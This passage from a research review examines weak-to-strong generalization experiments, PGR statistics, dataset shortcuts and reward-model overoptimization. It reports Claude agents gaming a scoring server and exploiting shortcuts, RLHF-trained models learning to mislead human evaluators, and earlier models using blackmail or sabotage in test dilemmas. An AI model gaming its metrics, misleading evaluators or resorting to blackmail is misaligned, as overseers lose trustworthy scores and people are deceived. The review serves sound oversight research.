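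Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the student on the weak labels, then train it again, with a different loss, on the examples where it is most confident. If *p* is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The replacement, (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q* with *q* between 0 and 1, never exceeds 1/*q*, so a wrong label has less influence when the student gives it a low probability. The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Burns and colleagues had found no benefit from this loss alone on their language tasks, and in Liu and colleagues' own tests, selecting confident examples accounted for much of the improvement.

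These results come from image classifiers in which only the last layer was trainable. Training a whole language model could also change how strongly it represents the misleading clue. Experimenters should record where both models' training examples come from. Researchers usually split one dataset at random, so the supervisor and student get the same mix and avoid this kind of failure. Human reviewers, by contrast, learned from code written by people but increasingly have to label code written by AI.

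### Which examples teach the student something new?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes that a supervisor reliable only on easy cases can improve a student on hard ones through training examples that contain both easy and hard patterns.

Suppose a supervisor can spot a password written into a program but not a subtle timing error. Some unsafe programs have both flaws, and the supervisor correctly marks them unsafe because of the password. The student can detect both flaws, so it learns from these labels that the timing error is also a bad sign. It can then flag a program in which the timing error is the only flaw. The student learns nothing about timing errors from programs with only the password, and programs with only the timing error get unreliable labels.

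Shin and colleagues call the share of such double examples the overlap density. In their simulations, a student with very few of them could do worse than its supervisor even on easy cases. As the share grew, the student overtook the supervisor and eventually approached the strong ceiling, while the supervisor's accuracy hardly changed. In their experiments with real data, including fine-tuned language models, more overlap was also associated with larger gains.

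Nobody labels examples as double, so the researchers estimate which ones are:

1. Set aside the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence, and treat these as purely hard.
2. Compare the internal features of every remaining example with those of the purely hard ones.
3. Count the examples that closely resemble a purely hard one as double, and the rest as purely easy.

With several sources of data to choose from, they sample each source once and then keep drawing from the one with the highest value of

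estimated overlap + √(2 log *T* / *n*),

where *T* is the total number of rounds and *n* is how often they have already drawn from that source. The second term gives rarely sampled sources a chance.

This account fits the finding that very simple problems alone don't prepare a model for complex ones. It also suggests that picking the easiest examples is a mistake, since they are the least likely to contain anything hard. The best training examples contain what makes other cases difficult, but the supervisor can still label them correctly for a simple reason.

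But the same process can teach the student a misleading clue. If most programs with exposed passwords come from one contractor, the student may learn to flag that contractor's style instead of timing errors. The supervisor's labels are consistent with both, and the method for finding double examples doesn't separate them either, because it looks for resemblance to cases the supervisor is unsure about, whatever the cause. The method also relies on the supervisor having low confidence in cases it can't judge, so it would miss a backdoor that looks harmless to the supervisor.

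### Designing the data for a code-security experiment

Researchers could test these effects by building several versions of one training set. In the basic version, half the programs would be unsafe, and nothing except the code would indicate which. Each further version would make one change:

- Reduce the unsafe programs to 1%, and keep enough of them in the test to measure how many the student catches.
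- Add a comment to every program in which a senior engineer calls it safe or unsafe, at random.
- Make that comment agree with the supervisor's label 90% of the time in training, but remain random in the test.
- Include programs whose safety depends on how someone will use them, and check whether the student's confidence drops.
- Remove the programs that have both an obvious and a subtle flaw, and replace them with programs that have only one.

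For each version, they would train one student on weak labels for all the programs and another on correct labels for the easy ones, with the same number of examples. Both would take the same test on programs with only subtle flaws. A third student, trained on correct labels for a random sample of the same size, would provide the ceiling. If the comment hurts the weakly labeled student much more than the one trained on easy programs, the first student is probably learning to rely on the comment from the supervisor's mistakes. If it hurts both equally, the more likely cause is how strongly the model already represents an engineer's opinion, and better labels on easy programs would not be enough to fix the problem.

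## When is a high score misleading?

Each comparison in that code-security design is a difference between two PGRs. PGR is a ratio, so it can change a lot when the models' scores barely change. It can also be high for reasons unrelated to learning from a weak supervisor.

### Dividing by a small gap

If the weak supervisor scores 88% and the strong ceiling is 90%, a student score that is one point higher or lower by chance changes the PGR by 0.5, as in the earlier example about judging excuses. If the supervisor scores 60% with the same ceiling, that point changes the PGR by only 1/30, or about 0.03.

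The supervisor's score and the ceiling are estimates too. If the errors in the three scores are independent and small compared with the gap, then

standard error of PGR ≈ √(*s*² + (1 − PGR)²*w*² + PGR²*c*²) / (strong ceiling − weak score),

where *s*, *w* and *c* are the standard errors of the student's, supervisor's and ceiling's scores. On a test of 1,000 questions, a PGR of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05 for the pair at 60% and 90%. For the pair at 88% and 90% it is about 0.6, so the experiment can't tell a student that copies its supervisor from one that matches the ceiling.

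These figures are slightly too pessimistic, because the three models answer the same questions and their errors partly cancel. Researchers can account for this by drawing many random samples of the test questions and recalculating the PGR for each. This captures only the variation due to the choice of test questions. Scores also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed, so each model needs several runs.

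*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a 2026 study of reward models, contains an extreme case. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a Qwen supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%. A student trained with the confidence method scored 89.20%, which gives

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 ≈ 15.4.

The supervisor's and ceiling's scores each varied by more than 0.4 points between seeds, about five times the gap between the two scores. The student's 1.2-point gain over its supervisor is modest and perhaps real, but the PGR of 15.4 is meaningless. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* warns that PGR can take extreme values when the gap is small, and also reports the accuracies.

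One such value can distort an average. If a second dataset had scores of 60%, 75% and 90%, the mean of the two PGRs would be about 7.9. Burns and colleagues report medians, which avoids this. Another option is to divide the total gain by the total gap, which gives (15 + 1.23) / (30 + 0.08) ≈ 0.54 here and weights each dataset by the size of its gap. Using two models with a wide gap in ability avoids most of the problem.

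### A low ceiling

PGR can be high because the ceiling model was trained poorly. The ceiling is meant to measure how well the strong model can do the task, but it comes from only one or a few training runs. Researchers may spend weeks tuning the student's training and train the ceiling model with whatever settings they started with. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and a well-trained ceiling model 90%, for a PGR of 15 / 30 = 0.5. If a poor learning rate lowers the ceiling model's score to 80%, the PGR rises to 15 / 20 = 0.75, although the student is no better.

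A student that beats its ceiling is a warning sign. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, plainly trained students beat their ceilings in five of 12 setups. Four of the five margins were under one point, which is consistent with noise, but a badly tuned ceiling would produce much the same result, as would human labels with enough mistakes to make them poor training data.

The ceiling can also be low because the task is too hard for the strong model. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, the ceilings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were between 7% and 13%, so even a student with a perfect PGR would have got at least 87% of the problems wrong. On two other datasets, one supervisor did better than the ceiling, and the paper treats PGR as invalid there.

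The remedy is to report all three accuracies and to tune the ceiling model as carefully as the student. If the student's method includes an extra step, the ceiling model should get it too. Burns and colleagues did this by training both models on the text of ChatGPT conversations. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses test accuracy in the main text and reports PGR in an appendix, because the differences in PGR between supervisors were uninformative.

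*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a companion measure that doesn't need a ceiling:

OPR = (error of the strong model trained on the supervisor's correct labels) / (error of the student).

Someone with a few correct labels could skip the supervisor and train the strong model on them directly. If the OPR is below 1, that would have been the better choice, however high the PGR. This comparison is most useful when correct labels are scarce. In the usual experiment, the supervisor learns from as many correct labels as the ceiling model does, so a strong model trained on those labels would roughly match the ceiling, and few students could beat it.

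### Choosing a method with the answers in hand

An accurate score can still mislead if the researchers used it to choose the method, for example to decide when to stop training. Burns and colleagues tried stopping when the student's true accuracy was highest. On language tasks, this gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. On the ChatGPT preferences, it added about 5 points. They call stopping this way "cheating" and use it only to show that students learn their supervisors' mistakes. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports that later models still learn their supervisors' mistakes.

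A legitimate stopping rule is less dependable. In one comparison in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, stopping training based on a validation set from the training source raised a Llama student's lead over its supervisor from 1.7 points to 2.5, but widened a Qwen student's deficit from 3.1 points to 3.8.

Part of the apparent gain from picking the best moment comes from selecting scores that are high by chance. If researchers score 100 equally good methods and each measurement of performance gap recovered (PGR) has an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.13 above the true value on average. With a standard error of 0.6, it will be about 1.5 above. Real methods resemble one another and share a test set, so the bias is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of attempts.

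The standard fix is to choose the best variant on one set of examples and score it on another. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of how information about test answers gets into machine learning results, cites earlier work showing that an unbiased estimate requires this kind of nested validation. Burns and colleagues took a similar precaution by tuning their settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets, setting aside GPT-4 and the other datasets during development. Their most impressive result, with the confidence method, used GPT-4 as the student, so they can't have found it by trying variants on GPT-4 until one worked.

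Held-out data gives an unbiased score for the chosen method, but a real overseer still might not have been able to choose that method. Burns and colleagues knew the confidence method was worth including in their paper because the ground truth showed that it worked. The method's assumption that half the answers are "yes" made little difference for most models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few settings. EleutherAI concludes from its own mixed results that people supervising a superhuman model would need a validation signal more reliable than ordinary human labels.

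### Nine agents and a scoring server

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study, published in April 2026, is the most instructive case because Wen and colleagues anticipated many of these problems and still ran into them. They wanted to know whether AI agents could do alignment research, so they needed a research problem with a numerical score, and they chose maximizing PGR.

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers chose this pair partly because training was quick, at less than two hours per run. They built three testbeds, each with an ordinary test and an out-of-distribution test.

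| Testbed | Training and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: which reply do people prefer? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics: is this solution correct? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding: is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

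They took more precautions than most teams do. They ruled out memorized tasks, balanced the coding answers by difficulty, and drew the programs from a range of language models so that one model's style would not reveal the answer. The agents' workspaces contained no ground truth, so an agent had to send its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data: training on all the weak labels, training on the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different vague starting direction, worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. After five more days, or 800 agent-hours, the copies reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

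The contest was uneven because the people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect turned the test set into a validation set. In the most extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random seed, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Some agents also gamed the scoring server to raise their results without improving the student.

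The meaning of 0.97 also depends on how Wen and colleagues built the ceiling. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 separately trained models. Combining models usually improves accuracy whatever labels they were trained on, so the fair ceiling for that method is a combination of 16 models trained on ground truth.

### Shortcuts in the data

On the mathematics testbed, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to pick that answer. This works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Voting is a legitimate technique, but here the score measured agreement among the models that wrote the solutions, and the student learned nothing from weak labels. The method would also fail on problems where most solutions make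 the same mistake, which is the case that matters in oversight.

A subtler flaw in the coding testbed was that a program's style predicted whether it was correct. An agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct ones. Drawing programs from many models had removed the bias towards one model's style, but presumably some models wrote correct programs more often than others. Agents also found that they could run the programs against their own tests, which is sensible in practice but bypasses both the supervisor and the student. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that relied on such tricks.

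Methods that used the shortcuts also scored well on the out-of-distribution tests, probably because these tests changed the problems but not the way solutions were produced. For example, strong models still solve harder programming problems more often than weak models do. An out-of-distribution test can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data, and designing such a test requires some idea of what the shortcut is.

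Established benchmarks have similar flaws. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of an answer, such as its word count. On HaluEval QA, which contains correct and invented answers, the classifier ranked a correct answer above an invented one 97% of the time without using the question. Another benchmark, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, and the same features distinguish correct from invented answers in those examples. A team that developed a method on one benchmark and tested it on the other would wrongly think the test was independent. BoolQ and PIQA, two of the language datasets from the 2023 experiments, were almost free of this flaw, with scores of 53% and 51%, where guessing gives 50%.

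Even datasets from separate sources can share a shortcut. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports that the preferred reply is the longer one in only 43%, 38% and 34% of pairs on three harmlessness datasets. Ignoring ties, a student that always chose the shorter reply would be right 57%, 62% and 66% of the time. The student would seem to have learned something general about harmlessness, even though it had learned only that refusals are short.

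### Did the methods transfer?

Wen and colleagues developed methods only on the chat testbed, because it had proved the hardest to game. They then tried two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and coding, adjusting settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's article, the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human-tuned methods had reached about half that. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

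This is evidence that the best method did more than fit the noise in one test set, but it is weaker than it looks because both new testbeds came from the same team, used the same pair of models and contained known shortcuts.

The second method failed on coding because it relied heavily on the student's answers without fine-tuning, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. So part of its PGR came from what the student could already do. A label-free baseline would have shown this.

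In the last test, Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which chat replies people found more helpful. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's article describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat testbed, so nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97. The 0.5-point gain is also in accuracy or a similar score, not PGR. Its PGR would be 0.25 if the gap were two points and about 0.02 if the gap were 30 points.

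### Poor elicitation or overfitting?

Wen and colleagues suspect that the failure lay in how they elicited the model's preferences. The method treats the right label as unknown and weighs two pieces of evidence about it: the weak label, and the strong model's own preference before fine-tuning. In a simplified version with two replies, A and B, where the weak label favours B,

log-odds that A is better = *m* − log(*r* / (1 − *r*)).

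Here *m* is how strongly the model prefers A, also in log-odds, and *r* is the chance that a weak label is right. If *r* is 0.7, the second term is about 0.85. A model that is 88% sure of A has an *m* of about 2, so the total is about 1.15 and the method overrules the weak label. A model that is only 52% sure has an *m* of about 0.1, so the total is about −0.75 and the method keeps the weak label. If nearly all the model's preferences are that close to even, the method corrects almost nothing and is nearly the same as training on the weak labels.

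Wen and colleagues report that Sonnet 4's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model only for a single-letter choice between the replies, and think that letting it reason first might have brought out stronger preferences. This is plausible. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results vanished in production, but the researchers tried only one method, and one such trial can't establish that.

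Still, poor elicitation and overfitting are compatible explanations. The agents kept this method because it scored well on a model and dataset where the strong model's answers before training happened to be informative. Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the data and models they were found on. The coding failure fits the same pattern. Both methods needed a student whose answers were already good before training, and nobody overseeing a superhuman model could check whether that was true.

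Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. The first would repeat the production test but let Sonnet 4 reason before it chooses. If the gain grows well beyond the noise, poor elicitation was the main obstacle. The second would run the unchanged method on the original Qwen pair with new chat datasets. If its PGR falls far below 0.78, the production system can't be the cause. Until someone runs these experiments, 0.97 is best read as the score the agents reached on one testbed and a poor predictor of scores on others.

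### Controls

None of the authors had predicted the tricks that the agents found. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that people still have to judge whether automated researchers have improved the property of interest or only the metric, and that the mistakes that survive will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. Anthropic could disqualify only the entries that somebody spotted. A good design should therefore make shortcuts fail even when nobody has thought of them.

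Researchers can remove some surface cues to the correct labels before any weak-to-strong training. To check for them, they can fit a simple classifier to the correct labels using only surface features, such as length, source and how often an answer occurs. If the classifier does much better than chance, the data needs repair. For the coding testbed, that would mean including equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs written by each model. For mathematics, it would mean choosing solutions so that the most common answer is wrong as often as it is right.

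Developing a method on several domains at once makes the result less likely to depend on a quirk of one dataset. Wen and colleagues recommend this for future work, and Chen and colleagues found in their later study of ten alignment failures that improvements on a single benchmark did not generalize. The final test should use datasets that were not used in development, with examples that other people collected in a different way. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the method with the highest PGR on PKU-SafeRLHF (about 42, because of that tiny gap) scored only 55% on another harmlessness dataset, where its supervisor scored 64%.

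Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the agents' tricks only when the cap was extremely tight, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With a looser cap, the agents budgeted their submissions and returned to the same tricks. It seems better to allow unlimited scoring on a development set, then score the method once on the final datasets after freezing its code and settings.

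The most direct control is to rerun the whole method on shuffled weak labels, the label-free baseline suggested earlier. In the example with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 90%, plain training on shuffled labels should leave the student near 50% on a balanced yes/no test, a PGR of about −0.33. A method that always picks the most common answer would score exactly as before, which would reveal the flaw.

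Averaging the scores of shuffled runs can be misleading, so it helps to look at each run separately. Part of the agents' 0.93 method is contrast-consistent search, which here uses the weak labels only to decide which end of its scale means "better". With shuffled labels, a method that did nothing else would pick the right end about half the time, so some runs would score as well as ever and others would get nearly everything backwards. The average would suggest that the method depends heavily on its supervisor, even though it used the weak labels only to choose between the two ends of the scale.

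Scrambling the labels also fails to detect shortcuts that the weak labels teach. If the supervisor tends to approve programs written in the style of the better models, the student can learn to recognize that style instead of learning to judge code. Its score will fall in either case when the labels are scrambled. Only the classifier trained on surface features, or a final test with programs from a different set of models, would distinguish the two cases.

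## Do test scores show how the trained model will behave in use?

A test score only measures how a student answers a fixed set of questions, even if the student used no shortcuts. If the student is used as a reward model, another model will train against it, and the 2023 experiments did not include that step. Burns and colleagues suggest that others test whether a reward model that was trained on weak labels and has a high PGR still works when an assistant learns from it.

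### How training finds a reward model's mistakes

Suppose a reward model overrates programs that hide their error messages, and an assistant writes one such program in every 1,000. A test with 1,000 pairs of the assistant's programs would contain about two such programs, so this flaw would lower the reward model's accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

The flaw matters far more once the assistant trains against that reward model. Developers usually penalize the assistant for drifting from its original behaviour. With the standard penalty, the ideal result of training is

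new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(*r* / β),

where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If hiding errors adds five points to the reward and β is 0.5, such programs become e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the others. The assistant would then hide errors in about 96% of its programs.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how this problem, called overoptimization, usually develops. The reward keeps rising, while the quality people would recognize improves for a time and then often declines. Gao and colleagues studied it without recruiting people by having a large "gold" reward model label the data for smaller ones. They found that overoptimization persisted, although larger reward models and more data reduced it.

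In that experiment, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the smaller models' mistakes come from their own limits. A student trained on weak labels may also learn its supervisor's mistakes, and making the student larger might not remove them.

### Experiments that come close

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* includes a mild version of the missing test, in which Llama students chose the best of four responses to each request. The paper's training method penalizes a student when its internal features move far from those of the pretrained model. Students trained this way picked the best response 2.2 percentage points more often than plainly trained students and 1.8 points more often than those trained with the confidence method. But with only four responses to choose from, a student will rarely encounter a flaw that appears in one response out of 1,000. The paper leaves reinforcement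 learning to future work.

Choosing among finished responses is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for choosing among responses, but that reinforcement learning with it can produce a worse assistant than with a less accurate one. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference.

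*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models' benchmark scores were loosely related to the quality of the assistants trained with them. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good assistants. But when the reward model and the assistant came from different starting models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to help. A weak-to-strong experiment that mixes model families could fail for reasons unrelated to the weak labels.

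The closest large-scale test comes from Wen and colleagues' 2025 work on label-free training, in which they built an assistant on Claude Sonnet 4. Its reward model learned from 5,000 comparisons that the pretrained model had labelled itself. The assistant improved faster during reinforcement learning than one trained with human labels. But another reward model scored both assistants, so a flaw it shared with the label-free reward model could have gone unnoticed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) repeats the procedure on a smaller scale. Its label-free reward model reached 71–75% accuracy on moral judgements, close to that of one trained on human labels, and each was then used to train an assistant.

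None of these experiments uses reinforcement learning against a reward model that learned from a weaker supervisor. *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of reward models that learn from human critiques, used a design that would suit such a test. It trained four assistants from the same starting model, with the same prompts and training settings, and changed only the reward model. The evaluators were independent of all four reward models.

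A weak-to-strong version would need three assistants, one trained against the weak supervisor, one against the student and one against the strong ceiling. It would need the ceiling because even a reward model trained on correct labels does worse on unfamiliar replies. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, such models scored 5.2 points lower on a new dataset than models trained on that dataset. Plain training on weak labels lowered the score by only another 1.2 points. Researchers should score the assistants against trusted answers at several stages of training, since an early check could miss a later decline.

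### Approval without correctness

An assistant may also learn to exploit the weaknesses of the people whose approval it is meant to earn. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that stood in for human approval, then had people judge the models' answers under time limits.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to evaluate the answer. One version used a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another used a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot replies.

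In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The model earned reward for passing the two simplest of the benchmark's tests for each problem. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
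|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so they had not become careless. But those programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

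Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the setup may explain much of this effect. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage. During training, the assistant saw only the opening of the passage, which lacked the information needed to answer about 87% of the questions. The assistant therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the obvious way to earn more reward was to make its answers more convincing.

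Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving the full passage to both the assistant and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they withheld the full passage again but kept the newer model, the assistant learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions, though they found that training had also truncated about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original study shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

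The dispute leaves out the case most relevant to oversight. In the original experiment, neither the assistant nor the reward model had enough information, and in the corrected one both did. People overseeing a more capable system would be more like a reward model that has read little of the passage and has to judge an assistant that has read all of it. That assistant could earn approval by being right or by being persuasive. Researchers could test this case by giving the assistant the full passage and varying how much of it the reward model sees.

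### When the supervisor writes the answers

Most weak-to-strong experiments use tasks that need one verdict per example, but people mainly use assistants to write things. A yes/no label shows only which answer the supervisor chose. A written answer also contains the supervisor's facts, reasoning and style, and fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce all of them. This can help the student, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, where student models learned from a smaller model how to write out long solutions, but it can also damage abilities the student already had.

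In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) tried to teach GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. A much weaker model, Falcon 7B, wrote the training answers, which had the right style but contained factual errors. One named John Wayne, instead of Paul Newman, as the star of a film about Billy the Kid. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the trained GPT-3.5 gave a pirate greeting and no rhymes. The original model had listed "conduct" and "construct".

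Gentler training doesn't fully solve this. In the paper's simplified mathematical model,

student's error ≥ (1 / (1 + η))² × *W* + (η / (1 + η))² × *S*.

Here *W* is the supervisor's error, *S* is the strong model's error before training, and η measures how strongly training keeps the student close to its original behaviour. The student takes on all of the supervisor's error if η is zero, and never learns to talk like a pirate if η is very large. At η = 1, the student has at least a quarter of each error.

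Somerstep and colleagues propose having the strong model rewrite the training data first:

1. Put several of the weak supervisor's answers into a prompt for the original strong model.
2. Add another training question and let the strong model answer it, following the examples.
3. Repeat this for the other questions, then fine-tune the strong model on its own new answers.

The new answer about the film kept the pirate style and named Paul Newman. The method also helped with mathematical reasoning and with teaching a particular way of explaining things.

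This works if the strong model can separate what the supervisor wants from what the supervisor got wrong. That is easy when the supervisor is teaching it to talk like a pirate and makes mistakes about who starred in a film, because the style is unrelated to the facts. But if all of a supervisor's example programs failed to check user input, the strong model might treat the omission as part of the task and copy it. Researchers should therefore grade written answers separately for the quality the supervisor is teaching and for the abilities the strong model had before training. An overall grade could rise because the style improved, even if the facts got worse.

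### Scoring by what the supervisor knows

Separate scores can also show whether a student fails where its supervisor would notice. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a weaker model's labels to train students to recognize harmless replies. They trained other students on the same labels with a competing goal added, such as favouring helpful replies. The competing goal caused new mistakes about harmlessness, and the researchers checked in which cases these occurred.

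They count a model as knowing a case if the version trained on correct labels gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. A supervisor that is confidently wrong therefore doesn't count as knowing the case. Their measure is

deception score = new mistakes on cases that only the strong model knows / all new mistakes.

In almost every experiment, some of the new mistakes were on such cases, and the score rose as the gap between the models widened. Passing the labels through an intermediate model lowered the score somewhat.

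"Deception" is a strong word for this result, because the score can rise without a change in the student's behavior. Suppose a student without the competing goal gets 3,000 cases right, of which 1,000 are known only to the strong model. If the competing goal turns 5% of the correct answers in each group into mistakes, 50 of the 150 new mistakes fall on those 1,000 cases, for a score of 33%. With a weaker supervisor, 2,000 of the cases might be known only to the strong model, and the same 5% loss would give a score of 67%. Reporting the share of correct answers lost in each group is clearer.

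Yang and colleagues' way of dividing the cases is useful even without a competing goal, because PGR can hide a complete failure on the cases where people need help. Take a test made up equally of cases that people understand and cases that they don't:

| | Cases people understand | Cases people don't understand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Student | 90% | 50% | 70% |
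| Strong ceiling | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The PGR is 10 / 25 = 0.4, but the student has only corrected careless mistakes, and it still does no better than chance on the cases people don't understand.

Most weak-to-strong experiments assume a cooperative student, so they can't show whether a student would deliberately behave worse where its supervisor can't check.

### Audits unlike the training data

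All of these scores may still come from questions that resemble the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how misleading such questions can be. Earlier Claude models sometimes used blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. To fix this, the researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model resisted the temptation. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%.

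They also tried selecting the training responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning, and the results were even worse. They believe this model was bad at identifying proper behaviour in such dilemmas. A reward model that is useful for ordinary conversations can evidently be unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

Responses that explained the ethical reasoning worked much better, reducing misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

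A very different dataset, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, did as well on the test and better in the audit. In its conversations, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and can act on its decision. Kutasov and colleagues think this data works because it teaches the reasons for good behaviour, though they don't fully understand why their methods succeed.

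Claude wrote the training responses in these experiments and the researchers could recognize the bad behaviour, so they were not weak-to-strong experiments. But if a model can, even under those conditions, improve on a familiar test without improving elsewhere, a high score after training on weak labels is at least as suspect.

A weak-to-strong experiment could therefore end with an audit that is quite different from its training data. Suppose a student learns from weak labels to judge the security of short programs, and the student's judgments are then used to train an assistant. Auditors could give the assistant a large project to maintain and check whether it truthfully reports security holes in its own work. Anthropic mentions Petri as an example of an automated tool that can measure common failures such as deception and sycophancy.

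Such audits cover a limited range of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out that their audit would miss some harmful behaviour. They also warn that training directly on a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. Researchers should therefore keep at least one audit unused until they have stopped changing the method, as they would with any other final test.
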